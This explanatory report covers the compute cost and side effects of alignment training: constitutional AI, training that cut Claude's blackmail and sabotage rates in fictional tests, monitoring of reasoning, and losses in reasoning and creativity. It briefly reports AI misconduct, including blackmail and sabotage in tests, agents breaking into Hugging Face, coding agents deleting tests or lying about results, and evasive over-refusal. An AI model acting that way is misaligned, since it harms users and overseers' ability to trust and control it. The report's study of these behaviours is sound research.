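In tests by Bai and colleagues, crowdworkers judged the constitutional models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both qualities. Training for harmlessness did not greatly reduce helpfulness. The constitutional models were almost never evasive, whereas the model trained on human labels often gave stock replies such as "I can't answer that" to sensitive questions.

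But the workers' instructions changed between training and evaluation, which makes it harder to compare human and AI labels. The human labels came from the earlier project, in which workers only chose the more harmful or less harmful answer, so the labels tended to favor evasion. For the new evaluation, the researchers told workers to prefer a thoughtful answer over an evasive one when both were equally harmless. New human labels under those instructions might also have fixed much of the problem. On a separate score for absolute harmfulness, the model trained on human labels also became steadily less harmful during training. The experiment is good evidence that AI labels can work, but weaker evidence that they are better than human ones.

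### Training on the reasons for good behavior

The list of principles has since grown into a long document. Anthropic published the current version as *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It has about 20,000 words, and Anthropic uses it in both supervised and reinforcement learning, according to the *Scaling Laws* podcast episode on the document (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026).

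Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how Anthropic builds training data from the constitution. They wanted to stop Claude models from using blackmail or sabotage in fictional tests designed to elicit such behavior. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on 30 million tokens of examples in which an assistant behaved well in similar situations lowered the rate of bad behavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with 85 million tokens of such examples it fell to about 1%.

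Training on a different dataset of 3 million tokens produced the same improvement. In each example, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Claude drafts and revises the user's message, then answers it and rewrites the answer while consulting the relevant part of the constitution. Rewriting the answer mattered most; without that step, the rate of bad behavior was 19%. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 3 million tokens takes 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than 0.2% of the RLHF run in the earlier worked example. Finding the right data took more work, and Kutasov and colleagues call trying many variants of a dataset one of the most important parts of the project.

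OpenAI's *deliberative alignment* (2024) also teaches a model to apply written rules, by training it to reason over a safety specification before it answers. The extra compute goes into generating that reasoning. If the model writes 600 tokens of reasoning before a 400-token answer, it generates 2.5 times as many tokens as it would for the answer alone, both in training and whenever someone uses it with reasoning.

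### Training on documents about the principles

Before the base model learns the chat format, Anthropic also trains it on documents that discuss the constitution, such as invented blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on more than 300 million tokens of this material reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%, and a mixture weighted more towards stories reduced it to 19%. In tests on a smaller Claude model, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

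For a model with 70 billion parameters, training on 300 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, or 18% of the RLHF run in the worked example. Producing the documents can take more operations than that, because Claude writes each one and then rewrites it with the whole constitution in the prompt. A 20,000-word constitution is roughly 27,000 tokens, and Anthropic's stories averaged about 2,500. If all the documents were that long, there would be 120,000 of them, and the rewriting model would have to process 3.2 billion tokens of constitution. With a model of the same size, that takes 3.6 times as many operations as the training, though the developer can avoid most of this by processing the constitution once and storing the result.

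Kutasov and colleagues report token counts but not the sizes of the Claude models or the compute used to generate the data. Outsiders therefore can't work out what share of Claude's training cost this training accounted for.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested the approach on open models and found it fragile. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign ships' crews to trading runs, and trained models on documents about clerks who follow a charter of fair allocation. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter later favored a more expensive crew, a model that had seen 190 million tokens of the documents followed the charter 90% of the time. The rate fell to 13% when 164 of the 8,192 examples instead favored the cheapest crew over the charter's choice.

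The documents also worked poorly as a substitute for examples. Even when all the examples followed the charter, the model obeyed only 53% of the time when a rule wasn't covered by the examples, compared with 19% without the documents. Baines and colleagues tested a simple fictional task, mostly with one run per condition, and AI companies may have better methods. Still, the results suggest that a developer who uses such documents must also pay for examples of the desired behavior and for checking the rest of the fine-tuning data.

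It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. In contrast to Anthropic's result, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects tend to disappear when the model is later trained to reason, according to Baines and colleagues' summary.

### Graders inside the training loop

In the original method, the judge labels the data once, and the preference model then scores the rollouts. Lee and colleagues also tried having the judge rate every rollout directly, from 1 to 10. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from the usual method with a judge of the same size. With direct rating, the developer doesn't have to label data or train a preference model, but has to run the judge throughout reinforcement learning.

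Developers now also give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks where no program can check the answer.

A grader as large as the policy that reads each rollout once takes 2NT operations, the same as a reward model of that size. If it checks ten criteria in separate calls, it takes 20NT, and the total for the PPO run in the worked example rises from 20NT to 38NT. The developer can avoid most of the extra compute by checking all the criteria in one call, or by storing the processed answer and reusing it. The compute for written explanations is harder to reduce, because the grader has to generate them token by token.

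In the talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) lists graders among the reasons reinforcement learning at leading companies uses far more compute than smaller runs suggest, but gives no figure for the graders' share of that compute.

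## How much of today's post-training bill is alignment?

Alignment probably accounts for a few percent of post-training compute at the largest AI companies, if it means shaping how a model behaves towards users. Most of the compute now trains models to write software, use computers and do other work whose results someone can check. But reasonable definitions of alignment can put its share of the same pipeline anywhere from about 1% to more than a third.

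### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Lambert showed an estimate of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divided their compute from the first quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2026. Pretraining's share falls from 67% to 7%, while the share for post-training, including reinforcement learning, rises from 5% to 55%. The rest, 28% at the start and 38% at the end, is other work such as answering customers' requests. The companies may still have done as much pretraining at the end as at the start, if their total compute grew about tenfold.

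The chart comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, via the news site OfficeChai. Lambert labels the later quarters as estimates but doesn't give a method or say where the estimates begin. The talk was on November 20, so at least the last quarter is partly a projection.

*Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a SemiAnalysis model that estimates AI companies' quarterly revenue and compute needs. SemiAnalysis builds its financial estimates from individual products, price tiers and types of customer. If the chart rests on this work, its figures for serving customers are probably better founded than its split between pretraining and post-training, because sales are weak evidence of how a company trained its models.

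Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving its models. That 60:40 split is close to the chart's 62:38 for late 2026, but it is only a partial check because it doesn't separate pretraining from post-training either. Cloud companies such as Amazon run Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for customers, and according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, it is debatable whether that compute counts as the developers' own. Including it would lower every training share.

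Even so, a large shift is plausible. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), pretraining most language models used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training them. Multiplying post-training by ten therefore added only 9% to the total. From about September 2024, new techniques for training models to reason made that expansion worthwhile. Epoch AI roughly estimates that they let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining, so that spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could match the results of spending $200 million and $2 million.

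Kourabi and Patel (2026), who also work at SemiAnalysis, report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so post-training alone drove 18 months of progress. Other companies shifted toward post-training later. Kourabi and Patel put it at about 5% of pretraining compute for Alibaba's Qwen models and probably under 5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the 55% figure can't be taken as an industry average.

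### Why the rollouts take so much compute

Developers now train models on tasks that take hours. Lambert shows Microsoft AI's measurements of a million rollouts from one day of a production run. The median rollout took 2 minutes for following instructions, 7 for mathematics and science, 51 for web research and 93 for software engineering. The median software task had 249 turns, in each of which the model might run a command and read the result. Longer rollouts also need more memory, because the GPUs store intermediate results for every earlier token, so fewer fit on a chip at once.

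In *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) trained open models on coding tasks. One run used 192 GPUs to generate rollouts and 64 to train on them. Some rollouts took far longer than others, so the researchers started more than they needed and dropped the unfinished ones once they had enough. They threw away 60% of the rollouts this way, and the training GPUs still spent 30% of their time waiting.

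In another run, many of the tasks were too easy. GRPO relies on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, so it gets no training signal when every answer earns the same reward. For 55% of the problems, every attempt succeeded, which made those rollouts useless for training, and the training GPUs were idle 74% of the time. The rollouts also grew from 20 tool calls to 51 as the model learned. On tasks that no program can check, an LLM grader adds more delay.

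### How much reinforcement learning is worth paying for?

If the chart is right, post-training now takes 89% of the compute that Anthropic and OpenAI devote to pretraining and post-training combined. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the best split in a setting small enough to try many combinations. They pretrained models on human chess games and fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written as sequences of moves. Then they used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if every move of its solution was right. They started the reinforcement learning from earlier or later points in pretraining to see whether the remaining compute helped more when used for pretraining or for reinforcement learning.

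With a small budget, nearly all of the compute should go to pretraining, because reinforcement learning does little for a weak model. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. Shen and colleagues summarized the results in a formula:

score = f(L) + g × log₁₀(C/C₀)

Here L is the pretraining loss (how badly the model predicts the next token), C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. The function f gives a higher score for a lower loss. Each tenfold increase in C adds g to the score, and g is larger for models pretrained on more data. More pretraining therefore raises both the score at a given C and the gain from increasing C. Under this formula, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning is about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with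 680 million.

These shares apply to puzzles solved on the first try. When the researchers counted a puzzle as solved if any of 16 tries succeeded, reinforcement learning barely improved the larger models, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

These models are very different from a commercial one. They used a vocabulary of 81 tokens, and every puzzle had a single right answer. Even the extrapolated budgets stop at 10²¹ operations, less than a six-thousandth of the pretraining run in the earlier worked example. The formula also assumes that scores keep rising by the same amount with each tenfold increase, which can't continue once a model solves most of the puzzles. Shen and colleagues also trained one billion-parameter language model on mathematics, and again found that more pretraining led to faster gains from reinforcement learning. They did not look for the best split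 between the two in that experiment, so the evidence that it shifts towards reinforcement learning comes only from chess.

The chess shares are also percentages of operations rather than GPU time. If reinforcement learning takes ten times as much GPU time per operation as pretraining, then 28% of the operations takes about 80% of the GPU time. The chess results are therefore compatible with a share of 89% at Anthropic and OpenAI if that figure measures GPU time. But they are too far removed from those companies' training to show that such a share is a good use of the money.

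### The compute outside the final run

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the runs that produced released models accounted for only a small part of research compute spending at OpenAI and two Chinese companies. They counted both pretraining and post-training as part of these final runs.

| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
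|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took research spending from the companies' stock market listing documents. They estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of operations used to train each released model, chip speed, and a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour.

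These results are uncertain. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending went to one video model, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the video models, final runs' share of the company's spending falls to 12.2%, which is somewhat too low because the research spending still includes work on video. Reinforcement learning costs twice as much if it uses half as much of a chip's peak speed, and Denain and Wu assume it uses 5 to 20% in their main text but 1 to 10% in their appendix. Still, final runs would make up most of the spending only if the estimates were very far off.

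This makes it hard to state the cost of any one stage. OpenAI's final runs in 2024 cost about $480 million, and its other research compute cost about $4.5 billion. A stage that took 1% of the final runs would cost about $5 million in those runs. Its full cost would be about $50 million if it also took 1% of the other compute, and about $230 million if it took 5%.

Even with access to the company's records, an accountant would have to decide how to divide the cost of an experiment that helped several stages. Training data raises the same difficulty. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train a large model that wrote examples for it.

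### What counts as alignment?

Most of what the companies buy for reinforcement learning teaches skills. Kourabi and Patel report that coding tasks are most in demand, and that DeepSeek used 24,667 of them for its V3.2 model. OpenAI has bought hundreds of imitation websites, often for about $20,000 each, where models practice using a browser. Specialists in finance, medicine and law write tasks based on their own work. In their account of OpenAI's purchases, Kourabi and Patel mention behavior only briefly, as "targeted post-training around behaviour" for the consumer version of ChatGPT.

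Purchases of tasks are only indirect evidence about compute, but the rollout times point the same way. Suppose a developer runs equal numbers of four kinds of rollout. The table uses Microsoft AI's median times and assumes that a refusal takes as long as following an instruction. It then counts the minutes that belong to alignment under three definitions:

- **By method:** a human preference, a reward model or an AI judge supplies the reward, rather than a program.
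- **By purpose:** the training shapes how the model behaves towards users.
- **By omission:** a developer who cared only about capability would leave the training out.

| Task | Source of the reward | Minutes | By method | By purpose | By omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a fault in software | Program | 93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Research a question on the web | LLM grader | 51 | 51 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow a user's instructions | LLM grader | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
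| Refuse a harmful request | LLM grader | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **148** | **55 (37%)** | **4 (2.7%)** | **2 (1.4%)** |

If post-training is 55% of a company's compute, alignment takes 20% of all its compute by method, 1.5% by purpose and 0.7% by omission.

The equal rollout counts are an assumption, and minutes are a rough measure of compute because an agent spends part of a rollout waiting for tests or web pages. With ten times as many rollouts for instructions and refusals, the shares under the three definitions become 49%, 22% and 11%, so the largest is still more than four times the smallest.

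Counting by method is easiest because technical reports usually list the training stages. It worked well for InstructGPT, whose whole tuning process was meant to make the model follow instructions, but it works badly now that developers use the same methods for many purposes. If SFT and DPO count as alignment, alignment took 16% of Olmo 3 Think's post-training GPU-hours, but nearly all of that time went to SFT on worked reasoning. Counting this way can also miss alignment training that uses other methods, since a program can check whether a coding agent deleted the tests it was supposed to pass.

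Classifying by purpose fits the usual meaning of alignment fine-tuning much better, and the estimate of a few percent uses this method. But one rollout can serve two purposes. A coding task may reward the model both for a working program and for an honest report of what doesn't work, and no rule determines how much of the rollout to count as honesty training. Separate alignment data makes the division simpler, as when OpenAI mixed a small amount of it into an ordinary reinforcement learning run.

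The measure closest to the idea of an alignment tax counts only the training a developer would omit if it didn't care about alignment. By this measure, teaching a model to follow instructions adds no alignment cost, because customers would demand it anyway. But outsiders never see the model the developer would otherwise have built, and even a developer who cared only about capability would fund some honesty training, because a coding agent that lies about its results is less useful.

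This definition also covers more than training. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the company estimated that monitoring models' reasoning takes about 20% as much compute as running them, according to Lambert. If that rate applied to every rollout in the table, monitoring would add about 30 minutes to the 148, and the share by omission would rise from 1.4% to 18%. Some of the monitoring protects the company as well as the public, so a developer with no interest in alignment might keep part of it. The rest counts toward Leike's development tax, even though it isn't used to train models.

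## Do aligned models do worse on tests of ability?

On broad exams, aligned models score about as well as the base models they came from. They can do much worse on particular tasks, especially ones missing from the tuning data, and narrow safety training can badly hurt a model's reasoning. Some of the largest published gaps come at least partly from how researchers asked the questions or read the answers.

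### What InstructGPT lost

Ouyang and colleagues found the clearest losses after plain RLHF on four public benchmarks. SQuAD consists of questions about a passage, and DROP's questions also require counting or arithmetic. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a text, and the fourth test is translation from French to English. The table gives the largest models' scores, with and without worked examples in the prompt. The last column is for the version of RLHF that OpenAI adopted, which mixes in pretraining text.

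| Test | Worked examples | GPT-3 | Plain RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | No | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD | Yes | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | No | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | Yes | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | No | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | Yes | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | No | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English | Yes | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

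Some scores rose. With worked examples in the prompt, plain RLHF raised accuracy from 61% to 71% on a test of whether a passage implies a given statement. InstructGPT also did better on a test of truthfulness.

Part of the loss probably comes from how the answers are formatted. SQuAD and DROP score an answer by its word overlap with a reference answer. If the reference is "25 to 44", the correct answer "People aged 25 to 44" gets 75 out of 100, because two of its five words don't match. A model that has learned to answer customers in full sentences will therefore lose points. A version of GPT-3 trained only with SFT scored 15.8 on DROP without worked examples, far below the original GPT-3, but 35.9 with them, slightly above the original. The examples presumably showed the model how short its answers should be.

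That explanation doesn't work as well for plain RLHF. Even with worked examples, the plain RLHF model scored 18 points below GPT-3 on SQuAD and 13 points below it on translation.

### Why pretraining text worked better than a larger KL penalty

OpenAI's fix, called PPO-ptx, adds a third term to the training objective:

reward − β × log(p/q) + γ × log P(pretraining text)

The first two terms are the usual reward and KL penalty, averaged over the model's own answers. The third rewards the model for predicting passages from GPT-3's pretraining data. At each step, the researchers calculated one update from its answers and another from the pretraining text, then added the two. They set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8.

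With worked examples in the prompt, PPO-ptx recovered all of the loss on SQuAD and about three-quarters of the loss on DROP and translation, and it beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag. Without examples, it recovered only 15% of the loss on DROP. Scores also fell with further training. When the researchers trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, its SQuAD and DROP scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. Labelers liked PPO-ptx's answers about as much as those of plain RLHF.

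Increasing the KL penalty, which keeps the model near its starting point, did not fully restore the SQuAD and DROP scores, and it reduced the reward a lot. Ouyang and colleagues tested values of β up to 2, which is 100 times the usual value, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with GPT-3 as the reference model. When β is 2, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under GPT-3 loses 4.6 from its reward. To make up for that, it would have to be so much better that a person would prefer it about 99 times in 100.

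The likely reason for the difference is that the KL penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts. Questions about a supplied text made up just 2.6% of those prompts, and more than 96% of the data was in English. The penalty therefore did little to protect reading comprehension or translation directly, while it held back the changes that customers wanted. Pretraining text covers a much wider range of tasks. (Researchers have since tried other fixes, such as averaging the weights of the base and tuned models.)

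### Does the loss shrink as models grow?

Anthropic's early results suggested that the answer depends partly on model size. Askell and colleagues tested models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. On two Python tests, a long prompt of sample conversations hurt the small models but noticeably improved the two largest. On Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered scores at every size, though changes to the test's formatting moved them by much more.

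Bai and colleagues reported alignment bonuses that follow the same pattern. They asked whether RLHF compromises the abilities of large models and wrote that the answer seemed to be "an almost-categorical no". TriviaQA, a trivia quiz, was the only exception among the language tests.

But the difference between large and small models could have causes other than size. The human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the training text may have suited large models better. The multiple-choice prompts also listed the possible answers, which tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

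In OpenAI's results, by contrast, the largest model lost the most from plain RLHF on all four tests when prompts included worked examples. On SQuAD, the loss was 10.8 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 10.0 at 6 billion and 17.8 at 175 billion. On translation, it was 9.7, 5.5 and 13.4.

The two companies trained their models differently, but the choice of tests may explain much of the disagreement. Most of Anthropic's tests were multiple choice. Three of OpenAI's four tests (SQuAD, DROP and translation) require the model to write the answer, as does TriviaQA, the one language test on which Anthropic's large models got worse. OpenAI's fourth test, HellaSwag, is multiple choice and is the only one of the four that Anthropic also used. OpenAI's largest model lost only about 3 points on it. The Anthropic papers therefore don't show that large models lose no ability when they are aligned.

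### GPT-4's exam scores

OpenAI later gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice questions from 28 exams and exam sections, before and after RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The prompts contained sample questions with explanations and answers, which makes the comparison fairly even.

Individual exam scores changed a lot, with 15 falling and 13 rising. AP Microeconomics dropped from 90.0% to 76.7%, while AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%. But many of the exams were short, and these changes amount to four fewer correct answers out of 30 and eight more out of 60. If we pool all of the roughly 3,300 questions using the report's question counts, the tuned model got about eight fewer right, a drop of 0.2 percentage points.

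The average could still hide a small loss in one subject. The score on the longest exam, a medical self-assessment with 1,080 questions, fell from 77.9% to 74.7%, which is about as large a drop as chance would easily produce. The comparison also leaves out written answers, because OpenAI thought its way of collecting them favored a model trained to follow instructions.

### Reasoning tests of base and aligned models

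Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, reported much larger gaps, with the base models ahead. They tested models with 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters. These are some of their results, as percentages of problems solved, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, eight examples | Tuned, eight examples |
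|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| Kimi-K2 (1 trillion) | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

The second column of scores looks suspicious. Without examples, the tuned 0.6-billion-parameter model beat the tuned trillion-parameter model by 17 points. The larger model is unlikely to be worse at school mathematics, and eight examples raised its score to 95.8%.

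The set-up favored the base models. A problem counted as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. The researchers made each of the base models' attempts start with a different token, which produces varied solutions, but they sampled the tuned models at a temperature of 0.05, which makes the 20 attempts almost identical. If a model has a one-in-five chance of solving a problem, 20 independent attempts will include a correct one 99% of the time, compared with 20% for 20 copies of one attempt.

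The researchers also extracted answers from the base and tuned models differently. A small helper model searched the base models' text for an answer, while the tuned models had to write their reasoning and answer in JSON, a strict data format. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that they left a comparison with identical sampling for later work.

The same differences affect their other tests. On MedCalc, a set of medical calculations, Kimi-K2's base model scored 76.2% and the tuned model 70.1%. The MedCalc results seem to contain copying errors, because two different 3-billion-parameter base models have identical scores in six of the seven categories. On a harder mathematics test, the base version of Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points higher than the tuned version with one grading program and 0.8 points higher with another.

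The study is good evidence that a large base model can solve school mathematics problems if someone samples it well and extracts the answers from its output, but it is weak evidence that tuning damages reasoning.

On *LiveFact* (2026), a test of detecting fake news, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 5.1%, mainly because it didn't follow the required answer format. The base version of Qwen3-8B scored 61.1%, close to the finished model's 63.6%.

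### Safety training of reasoning models

A cleaner approach is to test one model on the same questions before and after safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the *safety tax* as the drop in a reasoning model's score after this training, or zero if the score doesn't drop. The baseline is therefore a model that has already learned to follow instructions and reason at length.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, ran this comparison on s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on a tuned Qwen model. They used SFT, with five passes over 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. In one dataset, long reasoning came before each response, while in the other, the same short piece of reasoning came before each refusal. The reasoning score is the average of two mathematics tests and one graduate-level science test.

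| Model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| With long safety reasoning | 56.3 | 30.8% |
| With immediate refusals | 32.5 | 0.8% |

Training on immediate refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the reasoning score by 31 points and left the model worse than before its reasoning training. The safety training took only about 1.3 GPU-hours, so even training that uses very little compute can carry a large safety tax. On two other 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, training on immediate refusals lowered the science score by about 15 points. Training on long reasoning lowered it by 1 point for one model and 8 for the other, and the model that lost 8 points didn't become any safer.

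The experiment by Huang and colleagues doesn't show that the trade-off is unavoidable, although they describe it as seemingly so and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) makes an inevitable loss part of its definition. Every training example was a harmful request, with no ordinary questions to help the model retain its problem-solving ability, and the loss depended heavily on the responses. The fixed refusals were short, but short reasoning may not be the problem in itself. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that another study found a better balance between safety and reasoning when the safety examples used shorter reasoning.

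The prompts are unlikely to explain these losses, because the questions stayed the same. But a model trained on the same brief reasoning thousands of times may also use too little reasoning on mathematics problems. In that case it would have stopped reasoning at length, perhaps without losing its mathematical ability.

*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) shows how researchers can separate the two. Han trained a Qwen model to write short, plain answers in Korean, which cut the median length from at least 1,329 characters to 152. The tuned model also gave investment warnings less often, by about 22 percentage points. When Han controlled the length of the answers, the gap shrank to 3–5 points at 400 characters or more and disappeared at 200 or fewer, so most of the change came from writing less. However, Han could not confirm which model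 had produced each length-controlled answer, so the result needs repeating. A similar test for s1.1-32B would make the model reason for the same number of tokens before and after safety training.

### Predicting how people play games

The strongest recent case for a real loss of ability concerns predicting what people do in strategic games, which few developers train models to do. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and aligned models on this task, using 10,050 decisions by people who bargained over money, haggled over a price, decided whether to trust a seller, or played repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

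Each model read the rules and the history of a game up to a decision. The researchers then calculated how well the probabilities it gave to the possible next words, such as "accept" and "reject", correlated with what people did. They compared the two models in each pair on each type of game. The base model had the higher correlation in 213 comparisons and the aligned model in 22.

| Game | Base model wins | Aligned model wins |
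|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |

Prompt format accounts for little of this. In the main comparison, base models got plain text and aligned models got their usual chat template. Base models still won five times as often as aligned models when both got plain text, and 5.3 times as often when both got the chat template. Shapira and colleagues also tried ten wordings on the bargaining and negotiation games, including one that asked directly for a prediction of what a human would do. Base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons.

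The effect is consistent, but win counts don't measure its size, because a tiny lead counts as much as a large one. The comparisons are also less independent than they look, since 97 of the 235 involved Qwen models. The researchers excluded about half of the possible comparisons, either because a model gave too little probability to the allowed answers or because both models predicted poorly.

Aligned models did better in simpler settings. They won about four times as often on matrix games played only once, and about twice as often on choices between two lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the longer games, before the players had any history. So alignment probably doesn't simply make models worse at predicting people. The results also count against the idea that aligned models lose only because they are too sure of one answer, since overconfidence should hurt them on lotteries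 too.

Shapira and colleagues think that alignment pushes a model's predictions toward behavior that people approve of or that theory recommends. This works well for predicting a single simple choice. In a long game, people bluff, hold grudges and retaliate, and a model trained to give cooperative, fair answers may underestimate how often they do. This inaccuracy matters most to researchers who use language models in place of human subjects, and most of these researchers use aligned models.

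## Are aligned models less creative than base models?

Aligned models usually write better single pieces than base models, but their answers to the same prompt are much more alike. Base models may also be more original, though the best evidence for that is one small poetry contest. When researchers count only answers good enough to use, aligned models' answers are often more varied than base models', because so much of what base models write is unusable.

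### Three things that studies call creativity

*Quality* is how good a single piece is. Researchers ask people or an AI judge to rate it, or score it with a reward model. *Originality* is how far a piece departs from what a reader would expect, and people can rate that too. *Output diversity*, or variety, is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ from one another, so judging it requires more than one answer.

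A model can gain quality and lose variety at the same time. Suppose that two models each suggest five titles for a story about a lighthouse, and a reader rates every title from 0 to 10. (The titles and ratings are invented.)

| Base model | Rating | Aligned model | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt Wages | 7 | The Last Light | 8 |
| The Lamp Trimmer's Wife | 6 | The Last Light | 8 |
| Fog Arithmetic | 5 | The Keeper's Light | 8 |
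| Lighthouse Story | 4 | The Last Light | 8 |
| A list of exam questions | 0 | The Keeper's Light | 8 |
| **Average** | **4.4** | **Average** | **8.0** |

The aligned model's titles are much better, but it produced only two different ones, while the base model produced four. The most original title is probably "Fog Arithmetic", which the reader didn't much like. If the reader accepts only titles rated 6 or higher, each model has produced two. If the minimum is 7, the aligned model still has two and the base model has one.

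Researchers measure variety in several ways, which can give different results. The simplest is to count distinct words and phrases, but this counts a paraphrase as a new answer. Another is to compare *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model computes to represent the meaning of a text. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same content and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

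A researcher can also sort the answers by idea. "Time is a river" and "time is a thief" are then two ideas, while ten reworded rivers are one. If some ideas are much more common than others, a plain count exaggerates the variety, so researchers may report an effective number instead:

effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

where p is each idea's share of the answers. Two equally common ideas give 2, and a 90–10 split gives about 1.4.

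### RLHF compared with SFT

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made one of the first careful comparisons in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and also tested existing instruction-following models. They sampled 16 answers for each of 500 inputs, and measured diversity by counting distinct phrases, comparing embeddings, and using another model to check how often sentences from different answers contradicted or implied each other.

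RLHF models gave substantially less varied answers to the same input than SFT models did. On some measures, even their answers to different inputs were more alike, which suggests that the RLHF models used a similar style regardless of the input. But they outperformed the SFT models in evaluations by GPT-4, and their advantage tended to be larger on unfamiliar material, such as news articles instead of Reddit posts.

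The baseline in that study had already been through SFT, so the results show what RLHF adds to SFT, not how much an aligned model differs from its base model.

### Random numbers and games

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) used the base model as the baseline. They compared Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four aligned versions of each size. One was Meta's Llama-Instruct. The other three were made with Tulu, an open set of training recipes. They were an SFT version, a DPO version, and a full version that combines both with reinforcement learning.

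When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base models spread their answers fairly evenly. They chose 7 most often, but the aligned models favored it by a much larger margin, and Llama-Instruct chose it most of the time. By a standard measure, the aligned models' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base models' answers.

The results were less clear when the models produced ten numbers in a row. The three larger Tulu models used the numbers more evenly than the base model did, but partly because they avoided repeats, as people tend to do. Ten random draws contain about three repeats on average, and contain none only about once in 650 tries. For every aligned model, the most common result was no repeats.

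West and Potts also had the models play rock-paper-scissors and a version of hide-and-seek where the model picks one of seven hiding places. The opponent was a program that could see the model's probabilities and always chose the best reply to its most likely move. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost, for the larger models.

| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
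|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

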